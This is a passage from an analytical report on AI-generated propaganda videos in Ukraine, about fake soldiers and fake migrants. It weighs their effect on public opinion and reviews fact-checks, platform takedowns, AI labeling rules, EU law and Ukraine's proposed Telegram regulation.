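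A protest in Lviv followed on May 24. Yuliia Chubarieva, who had also started the petition against recruiting foreigners, organized it with her French husband, according to The Kyiv Independent. Football fans in the city displayed a huge banner reading "No to migration. Preserve the nation." The Kyiv Independent says in its headline that the flood of fake migrant stories is "working", and these events are much of its evidence. Some people were angry enough to act, but the events don't show that a fake video had made them angry. Committed nationalists would probably have opposed labor migration anyway.

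The petition is better evidence of wider concern because it had collected its 25,000 signatures by May 21, before the rallies. But signing takes little effort, and some signatories might have been reacting to a genuine report about construction workers. The Kyiv Independent describes no attacks on foreign workers.

### Officials and the draft law

Some officials discussed foreign labor publicly before the "Indian man" video became widely known. On April 9, Kyrylo Budanov, head of the Presidential Office, said that the government would review its list of "migration-risk countries" because businesses needed foreign labor. On April 20, Kharkiv mayor Ihor Terekhov wrote in a Facebook post that the country could not be rebuilt "by replacing Ukrainians with other people". The post received more than 20,000 likes. In early May, Ivano-Frankivsk mayor Ruslan Martsinkiv said that the city's municipal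 enterprises would not hire labor migrants.

Detector Media concludes that such statements set off the May wave. It analyzed 422 Ukrainian-language publications from May 11, 2025, to May 11, 2026. A quarter of them appeared in six days of May, and 63% of the May publications were negative about recruiting foreigners, compared with 26.3% over the whole year.

The study probably overstates Martsinkiv's importance, because his surname was one of its search terms. It also included only one TikTok post that was negative about migrants, so it could hardly measure the effect fake TikTok videos had. Still, the dates it gives make it hard to credit the videos with changing officials' minds. Martsinkiv had already argued in an October interview that immigration was no answer to the labor shortage. Terekhov may have picked up the language of replacement from posts that had been spreading since early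 spring, or he may have reached the idea on his own.

On July 21, six days after the Center warned about fake Indian bloggers, Halyna Tretiakova, who chairs parliament's social policy committee, opened a hearing on foreign labor. According to the transcript, she said the subject was prominent in the media and on social networks, and that an appeal from Terekhov's association of front-line cities was one reason for the hearing. She asked why the problem seemed twice as large when Ukraine was giving jobs to about half as many foreigners as in 2020.

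Terekhov said he was categorically against labor migrants because they would "steal" Ukrainians' jobs, and accused the authorities of rolling out a red carpet for them. Tretiakova replied that she saw no red carpet. Tetiana Tsyba, a member of parliament who supports easier procedures, blamed the difficulties partly on "a certain xenophobia" among Ukrainians.

By then, draft law 14211 on employing foreigners had lapsed automatically because it was a government bill and the government had left office, not because of the fakes. Two related bills by members of parliament remained, and Tretiakova said it was unclear what the new government would do. Deputy Economy Minister Daryna Marchak still wanted a system for choosing which foreign workers to admit, and expected the rules to take about a year.

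The hearing is probably the most important consequence of the migration panic so far, because it put migration on parliament's agenda. The videos may have contributed by drawing attention to it, but so did mayors, newspapers and a real shortage of workers.

### Exhaustion or preaching to the converted

One view is that such videos wear people down, as Sensity thinks the makers intend with soldiers. Fact-checking each clip would then make little difference, because viewers would still feel that everyone is lying and the war is hopeless.

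The experiments by Vaccari and Chadwick and by Clark and Lewandowsky support parts of this. The number of undecided respondents grew in late 2025 and again a year later, which is consistent with it. Aris also observed that Zelenskyy's approval ratings fell during the summer, while readiness to endure the war was higher than in April. A campaign could produce this pattern by damaging trust in the leadership without making anyone want to surrender. But his ratings could have fallen for many other reasons, and people may say they are undecided simply because the peace terms keep changing.

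The other view is that the videos mostly reach people who already agree with them. The KIIS results fit this view better. After more than half a year of videos in which AI-generated soldiers predicted collapse, only about one Ukrainian in eight called resistance futile, and refusal to leave Donbas was higher in December than in January. Turnout at the May rallies was tiny compared with the amount of anti-migrant content online. An OSW commentary argues that Ukrainians' willingness to resist makes them more resilient to destabilizing narratives. This is plausible, but one could equally argue that the people still willing to resist are those the narratives did not reach.

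The second view seems closer to the truth about peace terms, at least for any large effect on the public as a whole, but it is less convincing on migration. Texty concludes that the campaign achieved "a degree of success", and claims from marginal sources did reach national politics. The Regional EU Disinformation Resilience-related Network of Journalists' *"Renewal of Austria-Hungary", "Energy Crisis" and the European Parliament* (2026) goes further and describes the replacement claims as "imposing xenophobic and anti-EU attitudes on Ukrainians", but it monitored what propagandists published and did not measure attitudes.

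National averages could also hide serious effects on small groups. If videos of fake soldiers persuade a few hundred men to desert, or a few families to stop trusting the army's information about a missing relative, a poll of 1,000 adults will not detect it. Researchers would have to study soldiers and their families directly to find such effects.

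## What is done against the videos

Ukrainian officials, fact-checkers and platforms have acted against the videos without waiting for proof that the videos change minds. Warnings are the quickest and cheapest response, and the Center has issued them for one series after another.

### Warnings and fact-checks

The Center usually warns about a type of video, and fact-checkers then examine examples. Detector Media's *AI fakes on TikTok* relays the Center's alert about the forged street interviews and reports that detection services rated all the videos as entirely generated. It also explains how the series creates a false impression of agreement, which will still be useful to know when another series appears with different faces.

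VoxCheck and the government's Center for Strategic Communications debunked AI-generated pictures of Indians at a draft office, which combined the themes of migration and mobilization. According to UNN's *Fake news about Indians in the TCC generated by AI*, VoxCheck relied on a high score from the AI detector Hive and on blurred lettering on an armband.

Even a quick fact-check usually comes after a video has reached its first large audience. The Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* includes a November 4, 2025 screenshot of the TikTok account that posted the crying conscripts, taken only a day after the date of the earliest copy Malashenko found. By the time the article appeared, some of the account's videos had more than two million views.

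Official denials don't always stop a false story. The Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center's report *Monitoring of the information field regarding disinformation* describes false stories that recruitment officers had caused the deaths of a 15-year-old girl and a 72-year-old pensioner. Both circulated widely although officials had denied them.

Warning people about a tactic may therefore be more useful than warning them about a single clip. The Center, for example, warned that Russia was registering large numbers of TikTok accounts before Christmas and New Year and filling them with sentimental or funny AI content. UNN's *Holiday AI content as an influence tool* reports that the accounts switched to other subjects once they had an audience. Viewers who know this have a reason to distrust a familiar account that suddenly starts showing angry soldiers.

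Ukrainians seem to value such explanations. The USCC's *Strategic objectives of information influence* describes two survey waves in which respondents rated countermeasures from 1 (completely ineffective) to 5 (very effective). The rating for public education about Russian propaganda rose from 3.70 to 3.81, while the rating for blocking pro-Russian platforms fell from 3.69 to 3.56. Quick official rebuttals stayed almost level at 3.79. The differences are small, and the ratings are opinions about what works.

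### Whether a warning spreads the fake

People who read corrections of false claims that were new to them did not, overall, believe the claims more than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections, even after a week. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick found this in three experiments with 1,718 participants, reported in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (2020). They were testing a common objection to warnings, that they introduce the fake to people who would never have seen it.

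That is good evidence against the objection, but it concerns written claims. Someone can cut a video out of a warning and repost it without the warning. The press reports of the Center's July warnings did not name the accounts, which limits this risk but also keeps outsiders from checking the Center's work. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a still picture stamped "fake" and keep an archived copy of the clip for researchers.

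Experiments on advance warnings have found modest benefits. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues showed people short videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language. When the videos ran as YouTube advertisements, viewers correctly identified the techniques about five percentage points more often than people who had not seen the advertisements. YouTube questioned viewers within about a day of showing them the videos, so the result gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

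Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with a deepfake confession also showed that a video can influence people even when they know it is fake. None of these studies tested Ukrainians who had been watching war videos for years. A warning about fake soldiers could make them more careful, but it could also make them doubt real ones.

### Reporting accounts to the platforms

When the USCC finds an account that it thinks is spreading Russian propaganda, it works with the Center, the Security Service of Ukraine and the interior ministry to report the account to the platform. The platform then decides whether the account has broken its rules.

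From February 1 to March 15, 2026, the USCC counted 2.5 million mentions of mobilization, recruitment, desertion and social unity, by about a million authors, compared with 2.2 million mentions in the previous seven weeks. These totals include ordinary news, comments and reposts, so they measure how much people discussed the subjects, not the amount of disinformation.

The USCC and its partners submitted at least 159 channels and pages for blocking. korabelov.info reported that 29 pages and three posts had disappeared by the time the study was finished, while the USCC's own page gives a total of 30 pages and posts. By korabelov.info's count, about 18% of the reported accounts were gone, though some decisions on blocking may have come later.

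Neither report states how long the platforms took or breaks the results down by platform. The companies' own statistics can't fill this gap, because TikTok and Meta publish enforcement totals by quarter and the monitoring covered only six weeks of one quarter. The Polish research institute NASK has published a better kind of record of platforms' responses to its reports, *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (2026), which covers Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube and Telegram, among others. A similar Ukrainian record would show which companies ignore the Center's reports.

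Between November 2025 and May 2026, the USCC reported about 200 accounts. If it counted the same way in both reports, nearly 80% of them came from those six weeks.

Some of the blocked accounts closely resembled those the Center described in July. The Facebook page Dumky z nulya ("Thoughts from Zero", meaning the front line) posted AI videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers. It had only 13,000 subscribers but got more than 10 million views before it was blocked. Another blocked channel, news_worldd, had about 10 million views and had shown a fabricated protest against mobilization on Kyiv's main street. The USCC does not list "Diary of a Draft Dodger" as blocked, although its Facebook page was much larger, with 92,000 subscribers.

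Moldova's results look better. Its center for countering disinformation reported nearly 1,000 items in six months, and about eight in ten disappeared, according to Rudenco's *Strategic Communication Center sent nearly 1,000 reports to META and Google*. But those were individual posts, and a platform probably removes a post more readily than a whole page with thousands of followers.

When videos disappear from a platform, the platform has not necessarily removed them. After Moldovan police and media exposed a network of TikTok accounts that used AI videos to encourage protests, many of the network's posts became unavailable. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) says it was unclear whether TikTok had removed the posts or the owners had hidden them. If the owners hid them to protect the network, they could start again elsewhere.

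**TikTok.** Kovalenko, then the Center's head, said in 2025 that TikTok responded to disinformation faster than any other social network, according to UNN's *Ukraine has constant communication with TikTok*. He also wanted it to block whole hashtags, but TikTok had not agreed. Blocking the hashtag for mobilization would also block posts by real soldiers and news outlets.

In October 2026, the Center announced that TikTok had removed more than 1,000 posts about Alabuga, a Russian industrial zone that makes attack drones and recruits minors to build them. TikTok acted against more than 40 accounts but blocked only six, and it improved its detection of repeat uploads, according to a UNN report reposted by Pressorg24. TikTok cited its rules against exploiting people. Such rules are harder to apply to a video of a fake soldier calling for peace, so undisclosed use of AI is probably a better ground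 for removing it.

Platforms also have to remove channels as fast as new ones replace them. UNN's *TikTok deletes over 2600 Russian propaganda channels* reports that Kovalenko once said TikTok had removed more than 2,600 Russian propaganda channels since the spring, but that Russia still ran thousands.

The Security Service of Ukraine says that almost 500 pro-Russian YouTube channels and 1,529 Telegram channels and bots have been blocked at its request. It gives no date for these totals, which cover all kinds of propaganda. Some material appears where Ukrainian requests have no effect. The USCC found that a fake broadcast claiming Ukraine was microchipping conscripts "like dogs" also spread on the Russian network VKontakte and through Russian television personalities.

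### Labels on AI videos

TikTok requires users to label realistic AI video or sound they post, and Meta and YouTube have similar rules. These rules work for people who make videos for fun, but propagandists have no reason to label their fakes, so platforms have to find those videos themselves.

TikTok sometimes fails to label videos that are obviously AI-generated. From March 16 to 20, 2026, Detector Media collected 503 TikTok videos about Ukrainian mobilization that appeared under the Ukrainian hashtag for it. AI videos were a small part of the sample, but a few had no label from TikTok even though they showed the logo of Sora or another generator. They included fake speeches by officials and commanders. TikTok seems unlikely to label AI videos without a logo if it misses some that have one.

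TikTok introduced two more tools in November 2026. Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) describes one that looks for videos that use a public figure's likeness. According to Zakon i Biznes' *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026), the person first has to prove their identity to an outside company, then receives a notice of each suspicious video and can complain to TikTok's moderators. This could help a politician or a journalist whose face someone has used without permission, but an invented soldier has no real counterpart who could sign up.

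The other tool lets anyone upload a file to check whether AI made it. It detects only the hidden marks left by tools from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, such as CapCut and Dreamina, so it would miss a clip made with Sora or Wan.

### What European law required in July 2026

The European Union has two laws that bear on the videos, but neither did much for viewers in Ukraine in July.

The Digital Services Act, which was already in force, sets its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. They have to reduce risks such as disinformation, give reasons for removing content and let users appeal. Telegram says it has fewer EU users than that, and it was still outside the strictest tier as of June 2025, according to an analytical note by the Ukrainian parliament's Research Service.

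The law protects people in the EU, so it covers a viewer in Bulgaria who comes across the crying conscript video but not one in Kharkiv, though Ukrainians may benefit when a platform removes a video worldwide. The difference also affects research. TikTok doesn't give organizations in Ukraine structured data about posts, so Detector Media's analysts had to open the hashtag page twice a day and collect the posts it showed.

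The AI Act's labeling duties did not apply until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the warning about the wounded soldiers. The amendments discussed that year concerned extra time for generators already on the market.

The Act's duties fall mainly on companies that make generators and people who use AI professionally, although Zakon i Biznes writes that it obliges platforms to label artificial content. The companies have to put machine-readable marks in the output, and the professional users have to disclose deepfakes. The Act's definition of a deepfake requires a resemblance to existing people, objects, places, entities or events. An invented soldier resembles no particular person, so a lawyer would have to argue that the resemblance of his uniform or the hospital around him to real ones is enough. The disclosure duty also exempts personal, non-professional use, and an anonymous volunteer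 in Russia could claim this exemption if identified.

| Rule | Who has to act | In force in July 2026? | Protects viewers in Ukraine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's labeling rule | The person who posts | Yes | Yes, if TikTok enforces it |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms with EU users | Yes | Only indirectly |
| AI Act labeling duties | Makers and professional users of AI tools | No | Only indirectly |
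| Ukrainian bill No. 11115 | Platforms | No | It is meant to |

### Ukraine's plans for Telegram and other platforms

Bill No. 11115 has been before the Ukrainian parliament since March 2024. It would require platforms that carry news to open an office in Ukraine and to tell the broadcasting regulator, on request, who owns and finances them. It would also bar state bodies and financial companies from using platforms whose ownership is opaque. UNN's *Opposition tries to ban Telegram following Russian scenario* adds that penalties would range from fines to inclusion on a list of opaque platforms.

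Ukraine's parliament put a bill to regulate Telegram on its agenda in February 2026, according to UNN's *VRU committee supported the Telegram bill*. Parliament's humanitarian policy committee has backed the bill unanimously, Sereda reports in *A parliamentary committee has backed a bill to regulate Telegram*. 112.ua calls the bill "passed", but the other reports describe only the committee's approval.

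Countermeasures mainly target Telegram, which 62% of Ukrainians use as a source of information, according to an Ipsos poll. Officials are at least as worried about sabotage as about fake videos. Andrii Niebytov, deputy head of the National Police, said that people recruited through Telegram had committed 82% of the terrorist attacks that police had solved. But he thought a complete block would help only temporarily, because Russian intelligence services would adapt, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Блокування Telegram в Україні* (2026). He would prefer a way to identify anonymous users. State bodies and the military already restrict Telegram on work devices.

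The Ukrainian public seems to want tighter regulation of Telegram but not a ban. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 75% of Ukrainians oppose blocking it, and an Info Sapiens survey found that 63–64% want tighter state oversight of Telegram and TikTok (Censor.NET's *76% of Ukrainians see Russian disinformation on Telegram and TikTok as problem*).

The bill would probably have made little difference to the July videos. Facebook's ownership is already public, and TikTok already answers the Center's requests. A local office might speed up removals, but the provisions described in these reports do not cover AI-generated content. The bill could matter more for the anonymous Telegram channels that spread the migration story if it led to their owners being disclosed, as 112.ua says it would.

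### The free-speech objection

A government at war is tempted to treat complaints about the war as enemy propaganda. The Center's 2022 list of public figures, which mixed falsehoods with opinions, shows that the risk is real.

The monitoring behind the blocking requests raises the same problem. The USCC's list of "negative theses" includes the claims that rich men buy their way out of mobilization and that people are "paying with blood" for Zelenskyy's mistakes. Many Ukrainians could say either sincerely. The USCC writes that Russian operations now exaggerate real problems and rarely rely on outright falsehoods. If so, software or an analyst looking for Russian themes will also find Ukrainians describing those problems.

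The USCC also cites a poll in which only 8% of respondents named mobilization as one of the country's main challenges, and says this may be a sign that someone is artificially amplifying the subject. But people can be angry about how recruiters treated a neighbor and still consider Russian missiles a bigger problem.

Detector Media's sample shows that a broad rule could easily cover the wrong videos. Of the 129 videos it classed as critical, only 68 rejected the need for mobilization, openly or by implication. The others objected to things like a particular arrest or an officer's conduct.

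Blocking has already extended well beyond fabricated speakers, to real people and apparently true information. The SSU blocked 26 Telegram channels, with more than 400,000 subscribers, that revealed where recruitment officers were handing out summonses (*SSU blocks 26 Telegram channels that helped draft evaders avoid mobilization*). There are good wartime reasons to stop that. TikTok also removed the account of Artem Dmytruk, a former member of parliament who is under sanctions and wanted by the police. The Center said his account had spread narratives that echoed Kremlin propaganda (UNN, *TikTok blocked the channel of sanctioned Artem Dmytruk*).

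The bill's supporters reply that it does not restrict opinions. "We do not regulate content or users," said Mykola Kniazhytskyi, a member of parliament who is promoting it, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Rada wants to introduce Telegram regulation*. "We regulate the behavior of platforms." He added that the Council of Europe had reached no negative conclusions. But he also said parliament could strengthen the law before the second reading, and UNN's sources expected harsh amendments. The Council of Europe's legal opinion on the draft dates from May 2025, so it could not have assessed later changes.

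Kniazhytskyi's reply is fairly convincing for the ownership rules, but less so for a ban on a whole platform. The head of parliament's free speech committee says the National Security and Defense Council could impose such a ban. The Center works under the same council, so one institution would both identify the propaganda and punish the platform that carried it.

The objection that removing videos is censorship is strong when the target is "narratives" but weak when it is proven fakes. Removing a clip because the soldier in it doesn't exist silences nobody, and the same reason would apply if he praised the government. However, this justification requires the authorities to prove that each clip is fabricated, and detectors are sometimes wrong.

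A real soldier whose video a platform removes by mistake therefore needs a way to appeal. EU users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, but a soldier posting from Ukraine can't. In the first half of 2025, these bodies decided more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them, the Research Service notes. The Public's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal* reports an overturn rate of 59% for one body, in nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content. People appeal when they think they have a good case, so platforms' overall error rate is surely much lower.

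### Publishing figures and letting soldiers speak

Rumors about migrants spread most easily when nobody has recent figures. Ukrainian agencies publish figures, but the agencies count different documents, and the totals for April and May could not be published until after the panic of early May had begun. A monthly table of permits, renewals and actual arrivals by nationality would let a local reporter answer a rumor the same day.

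Accurate figures don't always make a good rebuttal. When propagandists said that Ukraine would bring in migrants to fill a shortage of more than eight million workers, the Regional EU Disinformation Resilience-related Network of Journalists replied that estimates of the shortage were 4–5 million. The correction is accurate, but it could alarm readers who hadn't known the shortage was so large. The number of foreign workers in the country, roughly 11,000, is more reassuring.

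The state says little about mobilization where the fakes are most popular. In Detector Media's sample, 14% of the videos expressed support for mobilization, but only 8% gave arguments for it or for military service, and top officials hardly appeared. Critical videos had nearly twice the median engagement of supportive ones. The USCC also describes a "vacuum" of government communication and recommends that officials talk openly about problems before rumors start.

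Videos of real soldiers can attract as many viewers as the fakes. One of the most viewed videos in Detector Media's sample showed a man in uniform who said he didn't condemn people who avoided service out of fear. Another, with 6.8 million views, showed Ukrainian soldiers congratulating women on March 8. An interview with General Andriy Biletskyi, commander of the 3rd Army Corps, drew 1.22 million views, according to the USCC.

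Viewers would soon notice if the army chose only veterans who agree with the government. Named veterans who disagree about peace terms would be more believable, and they would give people who favor an early ceasefire someone real to listen to. Using them would be uncomfortable for the government, and it has not been tested as a defense against the fakes.
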